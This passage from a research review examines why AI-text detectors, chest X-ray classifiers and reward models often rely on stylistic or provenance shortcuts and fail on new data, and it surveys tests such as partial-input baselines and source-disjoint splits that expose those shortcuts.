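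Some losses were still large. Leaving one family of models out of training at a time lowered average macro-F1 to 0.624, from 0.741 for classifiers trained on the family itself. The score fell from 0.881 to 0.527 for EleutherAI's models but rose from 0.555 to 0.610 for OpenAI's. Leaving out one kind of writing lowered the average from 0.903 to 0.800.

El Attar and colleagues then removed groups of features to see which ones still helped on new data. Three measures of vocabulary richness, all related to type-token ratio, accounted for most of the benefit.

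| Features | Macro-F1, familiar texts | Macro-F1, new writing and models |
|---|---|---|
| All 284 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| All except vocabulary richness | 0.689 | 0.575 |
| Vocabulary richness only | 0.780 | 0.894 |

The other 281 features added five points on familiar texts and subtracted eight on new ones. This largely fits the argument that stylistic features fail to generalise, but the results for the three vocabulary richness features contradict it. Vocabulary richness was also the most important group on familiar texts, so a developer could have picked it without seeing the new data.

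The test setup probably helped the classifier, because every machine text continued the first 30 words of a human one, so the two classes shared topics and the style of prompt never changed. The classifier had not been trained on text from GPT-4 or GPT-5.6-sol, but its training data did include text from earlier OpenAI models.

Classifiers trained on narrower data did worse on new data. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained classifiers on answers that people and the language model Mistral-7B gave to Reddit questions, then tested them on HC3, a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT. In both collections, they matched human and machine answers in length to within 20%. A random forest with 22 simple features had an AUC of 0.962 on held-out answers from the first collection and 0.634 on HC3. The AUC of XGBoost with more than 60 features, including the perplexity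 of each sentence, fell only from 0.997 to 0.904.

Even the better detector classified only 73% of the HC3 texts correctly. It gave human answers an average probability of 0.04 of being machine-written and machine answers 0.48, so at a cut-off of 0.5 it missed many of the machine answers. A lower cut-off would help, but choosing one requires labelled examples from the new source. Most of the HC3 questions (69%) come from the same Reddit forum as the training data, so much of the loss must come from the change of language model or from how each collection's answers were produced, although Baidya and colleagues present it as a change of domain.

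### A stylistic footprint

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, by Shan, Lee and Hao, offers an explanation of why vocabulary measures work. They compared about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 by eight openly available language models. The texts were Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. A logistic regression with 14 features, tested on equal numbers of human and machine texts, classified 91.7% of them correctly.

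Two features stood out. One was type-token ratio, which averaged two standard deviations higher in machine texts. The other was word entropy, which averaged one standard deviation higher:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

where p(w) is the share of the text's words that are the word w. Entropy is high when a text has many different words and uses them evenly. Shan and colleagues trained 14 classifiers in all: one on everything, one for each kind of writing and one for each language model. Type-token ratio was among the five most important features in 13 of them and entropy in 12.

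Text length is a possible confound because the human Wikipedia and WikiHow texts were full pages, while the prompts asked the models for 250 or 300 words, and shorter texts tend to have higher type-token ratios. Shan and colleagues therefore sorted the texts into four groups by length and trained a separate classifier on each. Accuracy was between 90% and 95%, and type-token ratio was the top feature in every group, so length differences can't be the main explanation.

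The evidence for transfer to unseen models is less direct. Shan and colleagues left out each language model and each kind of writing in turn, and the features kept much the same order of importance. Ten of the 14, including type-token ratio and entropy, never changed direction. But these tests compared feature rankings, not accuracy on the model or kind of writing left out, and two classifiers can rely on the same feature yet need different cut-offs. El Attar and colleagues' results are better evidence that a fixed rule can carry over.

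The signal was also weaker for some models. Accuracy was 92% to 99% for seven of the eight models but 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B, even with a classifier trained on its own texts. It was 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, where type-token ratio was only the fourth most important feature. Pudasaini and colleagues' averages also show that on COLING the difference in type-token ratio between human and machine text was reversed. Vocabulary richness has the best record of any stylistic feature here, but it isn't a universal mark of machine writing.

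### Text that a machine has only edited

Shan and colleagues next had three of the models edit human texts according to 31 instructions, such as "Paraphrase this", producing 273,420 edited versions. Their classifier, trained on wholly generated text, had correctly classified 93% of a test set of human and generated texts, but it flagged only about 28% of the edited versions. It flagged 8.5% of those with up to a fifth of the text changed and 32% of those with between three and four fifths changed.

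Whether a detector is wrong to flag AI-edited text depends on what it is used for. A teacher who allows spelling help would not want it to flag corrected essays, while a journal that forbids any use of AI would want corrected papers flagged. In either case, a detector's high score on generated text is weak evidence of how it will treat edited text.

Editing also moved the features in a different direction. Type-token ratio rose only slightly on average, and entropy fell. Shan and colleagues report that the clearest sign of editing was a large drop in the share of content words, at −3.10 standard deviations. This finding needs checking because it is inconsistent with their breakdown by type of edit, where the effects range from −0.01 to +0.45.

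### Comparing a text with its own rewrite

One way to reduce the problem of moving levels is to measure each text against itself. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2025), in *StyleDecipher*, asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite every text and then measured how much it had changed. The method builds on an earlier observation that language models alter human writing more than they alter their own. One of the features is

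similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn the text into its rewrite) / (length of the longer version)

A 100-word text that needs 30 word changes scores 0.70, whether it is a restaurant review or a news article. A second feature counts the word sequences that the two versions share. The third feature compares them using a neural network's representation of their meaning, so the system mixes hand-engineered and learned features.

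The detector had an average AUC of 0.89 on held-out texts by GPT-3.5 across news, computer code, essays and reviews. To test transfer, Li and colleagues trained it on one kind of text and tested it on each of the others. They call this a leave-one-domain-out test, but that name usually means training on all domains but one, which is an easier test. The detector had a higher average F1 on the new domains than the systems they compared it with, by up to 36.3%.

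The comparison favours transfer in two ways. For each F1 score, the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best result on the test texts, which hides the kind of shift that worsened the performance of Baidya and colleagues' detector. The machine texts in these domains also all came from ChatGPT or GPT-3.5, which also did the rewriting. The experiment is fair evidence that the features carry over between kinds of writing, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 would treat an unrelated model's prose as similar to its own. On RAID, a harder benchmark with texts from GPT-3, GPT-4 and another model, the system was competitive but not always the best.

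### When style features carried over

The fifth premise is true of many stylistic features but not of all of them, and the successful transfers had several conditions in common.

Broad training data helped, because a feature that works for only one model family gets less weight when the data include many families. El Attar and colleagues trained on text from 30 models, while Baidya and colleagues trained on one model at a time. However, the PAN ensemble's win on Ghostbuster suggests that broad training data don't make up for a lack of similarity to the test data.

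Matching topics and lengths also helped. Verma, Fleisig and colleagues gave ChatGPT the prompts that people had answered, or prompts derived from the human texts, and asked for texts of about the same length. A classifier trained on such pairs can't gain much from topic or length. One using the team's seven hand-engineered features, based on word length and word probabilities, had an average F1 of 80.5 within a genre and 76.7 on a genre left out of training.

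Matching was not enough to make the features generalise when the researchers searched through many more of them. Adding features from simple word-frequency models to those seven raised the score within a genre by 13.5 points, to 94.0, but lowered the score on a new genre by two points, to 74.7. Adding word probabilities from two GPT-3 models brought the score on new genres up to 97.0, so a large set of calculated features can transfer when the underlying measurements are good.

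The successes were also all on text written by a machine, either entirely or from the thirty-first word onward. Only one detector was tested on edited text without retraining, and it flagged less than a third of that text.

### Why a new model or prompt can move the features

"Machine-written" is not a single style. For a detector's training data, the distribution of features in the machine class is a mixture,

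p(x | machine) = Σ w(g, q) p(x | g, q)

where g is a language model, q is a prompt and w(g, q) is the share of the machine texts that come from that combination. When a developer releases a new model, people start to use a g whose share was zero in training. Its texts may have sentence lengths or vocabulary unlike those of any earlier model, because its developer changed the training data, the size of the network or the feedback that shaped its answers. None of these changes has to preserve the measurements that a detector uses.

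The size of the model that wrote a text can affect how easy the text is to detect, even within the same model family. Shan and colleagues' classifiers were right 98.8% of the time on texts by GPT-OSS 20B but 79.5% of the time on texts by the larger GPT-OSS 120B. The larger versions of Qwen and Llama were also harder to detect than the smaller ones, though the two versions of Gemma were equally easy.

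A setting called temperature changes the text without changing the model. A language model picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities. A temperature of T first raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to sum to 1. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06. A lower temperature therefore makes the model choose the more likely word more often, which lowers the perplexity of its text and tends to make the vocabulary more repetitive. The effect on detection can be small. When Shan and colleagues raised the temperature of one Llama model from 0.3 to 1.0, detection accuracy fell from 82.2% to 79.5%.

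Prompts can have larger effects on individual features. Some of the Reddit answers in Shan and colleagues' data came from a prompt that asked for a ten-year-old's voice, with limited vocabulary and possible mistakes. Their editing experiment shows how different instructions affect the same human texts. Its figures are average changes divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

| Kind of instruction | Type-token ratio | Word entropy |
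|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| Add detail | +0.07 | +0.47 |
| Paraphrase | +0.62 | −0.10 |
| Make it more concise | +0.80 | −0.61 |

Asking for more detail raised entropy, and asking for concision lowered it. A user can therefore shift one of the two footprint features in either direction without trying to avoid detection.

A detector that combines many measurements can stay accurate when the prompt changes. Verma, Fleisig and colleagues wrote five new prompts for each genre, including one that asked for the style of a high-school student, and their full system had an F1 of 99.5 on the resulting texts. Its F1 was 92.2 on texts by Claude, a model absent from its training data.

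## Do features learned by neural networks avoid the problem?

Stylistic features may fail to generalise because people chose poor ones. If so, a neural network that reads the whole text should find better features and transfer much better than a feature-based classifier trained on the same texts. The failures may instead come from the training data, since any method that learns from a collection where style correlates with the label will learn to use style. In that case, changing the training data should affect transfer more than changing the features.

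### Evidence for learned features

The best-known argument for letting machines find their own features is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton. Sutton observes that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features that people had defined. However, the essay is about which methods perform best as computers get faster, and does not discuss whether a score on one dataset carries over to another.

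Text detection offers a more direct test. Baidya and colleagues trained neural networks on the same two collections as their feature-based classifiers, ELI5 (answers by people and Mistral-7B) and HC3 (answers by people and ChatGPT). Five of the networks had been pretrained on large amounts of general text before the researchers trained them on the labelled answers, but the small convolutional network had not. The last row uses only perplexity, measured with the language model GPT-2, and involves no training on either collection. All figures are AUCs.

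| Detector | ELI5 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 | HC3 to HC3 | HC3 to ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 22 simple features | 0.962 | 0.634 | 0.977 | 0.783 |
| XGBoost, over 60 features | 0.997 | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.863 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.998 | 0.843 | 1.000 | 0.830 |
| DeBERTa | 0.953 | 0.889 | 0.991 | 0.876 |
| BERT | 0.994 | 0.908 | 0.995 | 0.949 |
| DistilBERT | 0.998 | 0.931 | 0.997 | 0.958 |
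| ELECTRA | 0.998 | 0.932 | 0.997 | 0.960 |
| RoBERTa | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.974 |
| GPT-2 perplexity alone | – | 0.910 | – | 0.907 |

RoBERTa did best on new data in both directions. When trained on ELI5 and tested on HC3, it had an AUC of 0.966, compared with 0.634 for the random forest. This is good evidence that a pretrained network can transfer far better than a short list of simple counts.

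This is weaker evidence that the advantage comes from learning the features. The convolutional network also learned its own features and was almost perfect on familiar answers, but on new answers it did worse than XGBoost, which used hand-chosen features. GPT-2's perplexity, one of the oldest hand-engineered features in this field, did better than either.

The detectors that transferred well all drew on a network pretrained on a large amount of general text. XGBoost also drew on one, because its features include the GPT-2 perplexity of each sentence. Pretraining could therefore explain the pattern better than who chose the features. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because the convolutional network was also much smaller than the others, with under five million parameters against about 66 million for DistilBERT, and read only half as much of each text.

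Good ranking did not guarantee accurate classification. RoBERTa, trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, had an AUC of 0.974 but an accuracy of only 80% at the usual cut-off. It gave machine-written answers an average probability of 0.999 of being machine-written, so nearly all its errors must have been false alarms, affecting about 40% of the human answers. DeBERTa had an accuracy of 57% and must have flagged about 85% of the human answers. A teacher using either network at that cut-off would have wrongly accused many people.

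A new language model reduced detection performance less than a new collection did. The RoBERTa detector trained on HC3 had AUCs of 0.976 to 0.993 on HC3 questions answered by five models absent from its training data. When both the collection and the model were new, the AUC fell as low as 0.858, on ELI5 answers by a small Qwen model.

### Commercial detectors and an old RoBERTa

Commercial detectors have the most impressive results for learned features. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, along with a freely available RoBERTa detector. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, product reviews and résumés, and had four language models of the time write a counterpart to each.

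| Detector | False positive rate, by kind of text | Share of machine texts missed, by kind of text and model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off separately for each kind of text, using the test passages themselves. This makes every detector look more accurate than it would be in practice, because a real user would not have the labels. It probably does not explain Pangram's result, since Pangram's error rates on medium and long passages were also close to zero at cut-offs fixed in advance. The human passages came from public collections, so some may have been in a detector's training data, which would reduce false alarms. That could not explain the low share of missed machine texts, because the researchers generated those texts for the study.

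RoBERTa's features were learned, yet it still flagged up to 78% of human passages of one kind. It is the same type of network that did best in Baidya and colleagues' comparison, but its developers had trained it on text by GPT-2, a model from 2019. The two studies used different test texts, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they make it hard to argue that learned features are enough.

Pangram's low error rates apply to entirely machine-written text. It missed many scientific abstracts that a language model had only rewritten.

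### Why fine-tuned detectors transfer unevenly

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, examined why a network transfers to one collection and not to another. They had seven language models write abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions, using six styles of prompt. They removed obvious giveaways such as "Certainly!", bullet points and asterisks, and asked the models to match the length of the human texts. Then they trained a separate detector for every combination of model, prompt and kind of text, 168 for each of two pretrained networks.

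Accuracy was nearly perfect when training and test conditions matched. It fell to between 80% and 89% when the training or test texts were generated with a prompt that included three human-written examples. It fell most when the kind of text changed. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts were only 57% accurate on news, while those trained on reviews or answers did better on news.

To explain the losses, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features, including tense, pronouns and readability. For each feature they calculated the gap between human and machine texts in the training data and in the test data:

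shift = (human − machine, in training) − (human − machine, in test)

They then checked whether the shifts correlated with accuracy. The strongest correlations were with different features in each network. When the language model changed, DeBERTa's accuracy correlated most strongly with shifts in the use of past tenses (0.42), and RoBERTa's with shifts in the use of the word "it" (0.39). Both networks were trained on the same texts, so they seem to have learned partly different signs of machine writing.

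After correction for testing 80 features, no single feature explained why detectors did worse on a different kind of text. Passive voice, which is common in abstracts, came closest, with correlations of about 0.3. The method may also have missed some effects, because a linear correlation with the shift would be close to zero if a detector did equally badly when a gap widened and when it narrowed.

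These results are consistent with the view that learned features, like hand-engineered ones, can depend on a collection's style, but are harder to identify. The results do not prove this, because the correlations do not show what the networks used.

### Chest X-rays that give away the hospital

Learned features have failed in this way in medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH X-rays.

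| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 0.931 |
| Both together, ranking patients only by hospital | 0.861 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana, a third hospital network | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals together than on either alone. This is possible because an AUC compares pairs of patients, and when one patient comes from each hospital, knowing the hospital is usually enough to rank them correctly. A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays.

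The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Zech and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. Every training set had 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals and the same overall rate of pneumonia, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. Making pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other improved the network's score on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana. The network and the amount of data stayed the same, so the link between hospital and label must have caused the difference.

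During the pandemic, several research groups built X-ray collections with the same flaw as the ISOT news corpus, taking images of COVID-19 patients from one source and all the others from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design and found that a network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. The network relied partly on the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. When the researchers moved such a marker from a COVID-19 image to a healthy one, the predicted odds of disease rose.

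DeGrave and colleagues also tried simpler models, including a logistic regression on features that a network had learned from ordinary photographs. These features stayed fixed during training on X-rays, but performance still fell at least as much at new hospitals. Broad pretraining evidently gives little protection when every positive example comes from one source, because general-purpose features can also describe a marker or the edge of an image.

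Later work suggests that the quality of a collection matters a great deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 collections for shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled from public images, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had assembled. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

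### Larger and newer medical models

Better networks have not removed the problem. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven kinds of network on each of four large X-ray collections. All seven did well on new X-rays from the collection they were trained on. The networks trained on the Spanish collection PadChest, for example, had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on PadChest but only 0.53 to 0.65 on CheXpert, from Stanford. A classifier could also identify which collection an image came from almost perfectly, even though all the images were taken from the same angle.

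Rafferty and Rajan trained each network once, and some results look unstable. Two similar networks trained on X-rays from Boston had AUCs of 0.872 and 0.875 there, but 0.860 and 0.485 on PadChest. The study is stronger evidence of a consistent drop in performance on data from new hospitals than of which network is best.

Foundation models learn from very large and varied collections before people adapt them to particular tasks, which might make them less prone to shortcuts. One shortcut does seem weaker in a foundation model than in an earlier network. Chest drains treat a collapsed lung, so an X-ray with a drain often comes from a patient who has already been diagnosed. The earlier network had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested a foundation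 model on the same collection and found AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, a program had assigned many of the drain labels and had missed a drain in three of the five images checked by eye, so labelling errors could be hiding part of the gap.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) found a different shortcut in newer models. They used an image generator to add one disease to a healthy X-ray, and in every model they tested, this raised the predictions for unrelated diseases. Some of the increase was legitimate, because the generator often enlarged the heart without being instructed to. But a model trained on X-rays from several hospitals relied on this shortcut more than a similar one trained on NIH data alone.

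Varied data probably failed to help here because sick patients tend to have several diseases at once in every hospital. Adding hospitals can weaken a link that differs between hospitals, such as one involving marker style, but does little against a link that is the same everywhere. The models with more varied training data still had higher AUCs on most diseases at other hospitals, although their training may have included X-rays from those hospitals.

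The collection an X-ray comes from also affects how foundation models represent it. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) measured how far 18 models agreed with one another about each of 2,500 X-rays. The source collection alone accounted for 48% of the variation in agreement, and the 14 medical findings for 10%. This does not show that the models rely on shortcuts, since a model can represent the source without using it to make a diagnosis.

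### Traces of the camera

Unlike a drain or a marker in an X-ray, the cues studied in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) are invisible to people. They include traces of the camera model and of JPEG compression, the usual way of making image files smaller. The researchers assigned one of 22 compression settings to each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each training photograph received its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 network at each of several values of p.

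As p increased, the network relied more on compression. Its accuracy rose on test photographs compressed in the same way and fell on the original ones. Its predictions also became more sensitive to resizing and other traces that the experiment had not tied to the categories, so the network had learned to use fine pixel patterns in general.

Stojnić and colleagues found the same link, though much weaker, in ordinary data. It was stronger in ImageNet-21k than in the smaller ImageNet-1k (0.067 versus 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1). Four kinds of network were all more sensitive to compression and camera traces after training on ImageNet-21k. More data therefore made the shortcut worse, presumably because the link was stronger, though small differences in how developers trained the networks could also have contributed.

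The DINO networks, which learn from photographs without labels or captions, were less sensitive to these traces, as one would expect if labels make a trace useful. But networks that were sensitive to the traces were better at a different task, recognising AI-generated pictures.

### Reward models and model judges

Developers of language models now depend on learned classifiers of style and quality in their own work. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. It learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. If r is the score, the usual formula for the probability that answer A beats answer B is

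P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is logistic regression on the difference between two scores. If two answers are equally good but length adds one point to the longer answer's score, its predicted chance of winning rises from 50% to 73%.

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are systematically over-represented among those people prefer, so a reward model can learn length as a stand-in for quality. The paper traces the link between length and reward from the first uses of training with reward models to models of 2026. It lists other biases, including preferences for answers that agree with the user and for redundant white space.

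Many of these cues would be familiar to a designer of stylistic features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures four biases by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that produce bold text. The reward models have these biases even though they take the whole answer as input and were not designed to count any of these things.

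Length is partly a real cue, because people sometimes want a fuller answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which two methods of removing reward models' link with length also made the models worse at predicting people's choices. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

A fairer test keeps the quality of the answer fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared concise correct answers to school mathematics problems with wordy correct ones that averaged 477 words. An older reward model built on DeBERTa favoured wordiness, while some of the best recent ones penalised it. These newer models had still learned to use length, but in the opposite direction, although it should not have affected their scores.

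Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Yann Dubois and colleagues reported in 2024 that the baseline model won 23% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64% when asked to be verbose. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, so the difference may not be due entirely to a bias towards length.

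Newer benchmarks use cases where style is a misleading guide to quality. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would therefore get every pair wrong.

### When better scores carry over

In many cases a better score on familiar data does predict a better score on new data. John Miller and colleagues showed this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which compared many image classifiers on a familiar test set and a new one. The results often lay close to a straight line:

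Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data would have 78% on new data, and one with 99% would have 97%. The pattern held across model types, training set sizes and training times. If it always held, a developer could choose the classifier with the best in-distribution score.

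A shortcut can break the pattern. In the earlier example with two cues, the classifier that relied on style did better on the training collection than one that used only content, but far worse where style was misleading. The effect was milder in Zech and colleagues' experiment, where a stronger link between hospital and disease improved only the internal score.

Miller and colleagues noted exceptions, including tissue images from a new hospital. In a 2022 paper, Damien Teney and colleagues found an inverse correlation between performance on familiar and new data in that same collection. They argued that earlier studies had missed such cases because they compared models that were too similar.

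In Baidya and colleagues' study, detectors that did better on familiar texts also tended to do better on new ones. Across twelve detectors, the rank correlation between AUC on familiar texts and AUC on new texts is about 0.8 for those trained on ELI5 and 0.6 for those trained on HC3, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. But the two best detectors on HC3, XGBoost and the convolutional network, came only sixth and eighth on ELI5. When the scores on familiar texts are all above 0.99, the differences between them are little help in predicting performance on new texts.

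Rafferty and Rajan's X-ray results do not follow it. The same calculation, using each network's average AUC on the other three collections, gives rank correlations of −0.75, −0.61, 0.28 and 0.59 for the four training collections. Each correlation is based on only seven networks with one training run each, so none is reliable by itself. Together, they give a hospital no good reason to expect the network with the best published score to perform best on the hospital's own patients.

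### Comparisons that change one thing at a time

Comparisons of neural networks with hand-engineered features tend to change three variables at once. The first is whether people chose the features or the model learned them. The second is how varied the training data were, including any pretraining data, and whether each example's source correlated with its label. The third is model size. RoBERTa differs from a random forest with 22 features in all three, so we cannot tell which difference caused its better transfer.

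Several experiments come closer to changing only one.

| Source | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | How strongly hospital predicted disease | Network, number of patients | A stronger link raised only the internal score |
| Stojnić and colleagues | How strongly compression predicted the category | Network, photographs | A stronger link increased reliance on compression |
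| Jabbour and colleagues | The task from which the network learned its features | Kind of network, data for the final task | AUC of 0.66 or 0.84 |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Size of the model | X-rays | Small models lost as much as large ones |
| Baidya and colleagues | Size of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters | Measurement (perplexity), test texts | AUC fell from 0.910 to 0.892 on HC3 and rose from 0.907 to 0.931 on ELI5 |

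The third row comes from *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), in which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues trained networks to diagnose heart failure. In the training data, patients with heart failure were mostly older, but in the test data age did not help with the diagnosis. A network trained in the usual way had an AUC of 0.66. Another network first learned its features by diagnosing pneumonia in patients whose age was unrelated to the diagnosis, and then adjusted only its final layer on the heart-failure data. Its AUC was 0.84. Adjusting only the final layer also limited how much the network could learn to rely on age, so the source of the features may not explain the whole gain.

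In these experiments, changing the link between provenance and label had a clear and repeatable effect, while changing model size had little or none. Size could still matter over a wider range. Larger networks also benefit more from varied pretraining data, which may explain most of their advantage.

Research on image classifiers supports the same ordering. CLIP, a network trained on photographs and captions from the web, lost much less accuracy on new kinds of photograph than earlier networks did. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes, including the number of training images, the use of captions and the choice of training photographs. They concluded that CLIP's more diverse training photographs explained most of the difference.

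None of these experiments isolates the effect of having people, rather than a network, choose the features. The closest is Baidya and colleagues' comparison of XGBoost with the convolutional network, because both trained on the same labelled answers. The hand-engineered features transferred better in both directions, by 0.06 and 0.03, but the comparison is still confounded because the sentence perplexities gave XGBoost indirect access to GPT-2's training data.

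Two cases from earlier sections suggest that the choice of features matters less than the training data. El Attar and colleagues' hand-engineered features generalised well after training on text from 30 language models, while the features DistilBERT learned from the ISOT news corpus failed on new topics. No network could have made up for the kinds of article missing from that corpus.

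## Tests that expose a shortcut and repairs that have been tried

An ordinary held-out test cannot reveal a shortcut present throughout a collection, so a developer who suspects one needs other tests. Some detect cues in the dataset, and others check whether a trained classifier uses them, since a dataset can contain a strong cue that a particular classifier does not use.

### Giving the classifier too little information

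A partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives only a part of the input, chosen because it should not suffice for the task. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give the procedure:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples.
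4. Test it on the reduced test examples.

The third step is necessary because a model trained on whole examples might fail on fragments only because it has never seen any.

In a collection of texts, the part of the input tested can be metadata such as the date, web address or file format. In an extreme case, the subject field alone labelled every ISOT article correctly. If a model given only that part scores well above always guessing the most common label, the part contains a cue. The score doesn't identify the cue, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out, or show that a model given the full input uses it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) adds.

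A stylistic classifier for fake news is close to a partial-input baseline because its features leave out what an article claims. A very high score therefore suggests a problem with the dataset. In AI-text detection, style is the intended evidence, so a useful baseline must leave out more, for example by using only the length of the text.

A dataset can contain a shortcut even when a baseline fails to find it. Feng and colleagues showed this by encoding the labels in the text of the SNLI inference dataset. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the two words together revealed the label.

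| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither sentence's code word predicts the label by itself. But a model that reads both sentences can label every example correctly from the two code words, without understanding either sentence.

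Something similar happens in the real data. BERT scored 88.3% on SNLI with the full input and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. When Feng and colleagues added only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, it scored 74.6%. The extra 4.5 points equal 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model missed. In one of these examples, the model was given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", and correctly predicted "contradiction". Similar training examples had children smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the noun looks useless to a person, although people do tend to smile at cameras.

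### Small models and deleted features

A developer can also restrict the model instead of the input, either by training a decision tree with only one to four questions, as Hays and colleagues did, or by training an ordinary classifier on a few hundred texts, as Verma did with 543 articles. If the restricted model does nearly as well as the full one, a simple rule predicts the label. A one-question tree also shows what that rule is.

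The rule may not be an artefact, since some tasks are easy, so someone has to check whether it would hold elsewhere. A poor score from a small model does not rule out cues that depend on combinations of features. For example, a logistic regression with one weight per code word would give all three labels the same probability on the code words above.

Deleting the strongest features tests whether a dataset's predictive information is concentrated in a few features or spread across many. The developer ranks the features by weight, removes the top ones, retrains and tests again. A large fall in performance shows that the deleted features carried information that the others lacked, but not that the information was spurious. A small fall can mean that the deleted features were unimportant or that others carry the same information. If a feature set includes the numbers of words, characters and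 sentences, deleting any one of them will reduce performance only slightly, because the other two still indicate the length of the text. It is better to delete related features as a group.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, from how much the existing classifier depends on the features to what another classifier could achieve on the same dataset without them. Verma, for example, retrained after removing the 1,000 strongest words from ISOT.

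### Holding out whole sources

In a source-disjoint split, all the texts from one publisher, author or website go into either the training set or the test set. The developer repeats the experiment until every source has been in the test set. A fall in the score suggests that the classifier relied on something specific to its training sources. But the test source may also be harder to classify, so the fair comparison is with a classifier trained on other texts from that source, as with the PAN and COLING benchmarks.

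A good score on data from a new source is reassuring only if the shortcut is missing or reversed in that data. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* that some out-of-distribution tests do not meet this condition. A program can split a photograph into components of coarse and fine detail, called frequencies. Wang and colleagues searched for small sets of frequencies, about 5% of the total, from which a trained network could still recognise a class of object. Most of these sets corresponded to textures. One network recognised 66% of ordinary photographs of window screens, but 94% after a filter removed everything except the screens' characteristic frequencies.

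They then compared classes with and without such a shortcut. On photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects, which leave most textures intact, the networks did better on the shortcut classes. On cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions, the networks did worse on the shortcut classes. A developer who tested only on the noisy and blurred photographs would have misjudged how well the networks generalise. The classes may also differ in difficulty, but that alone would not explain the reversal between test sets.

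Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks have the same fault, because their spurious correlations do not change in ways that would harm a classifier. This would help explain why classifiers that score better on familiar data so often score better on new data too.

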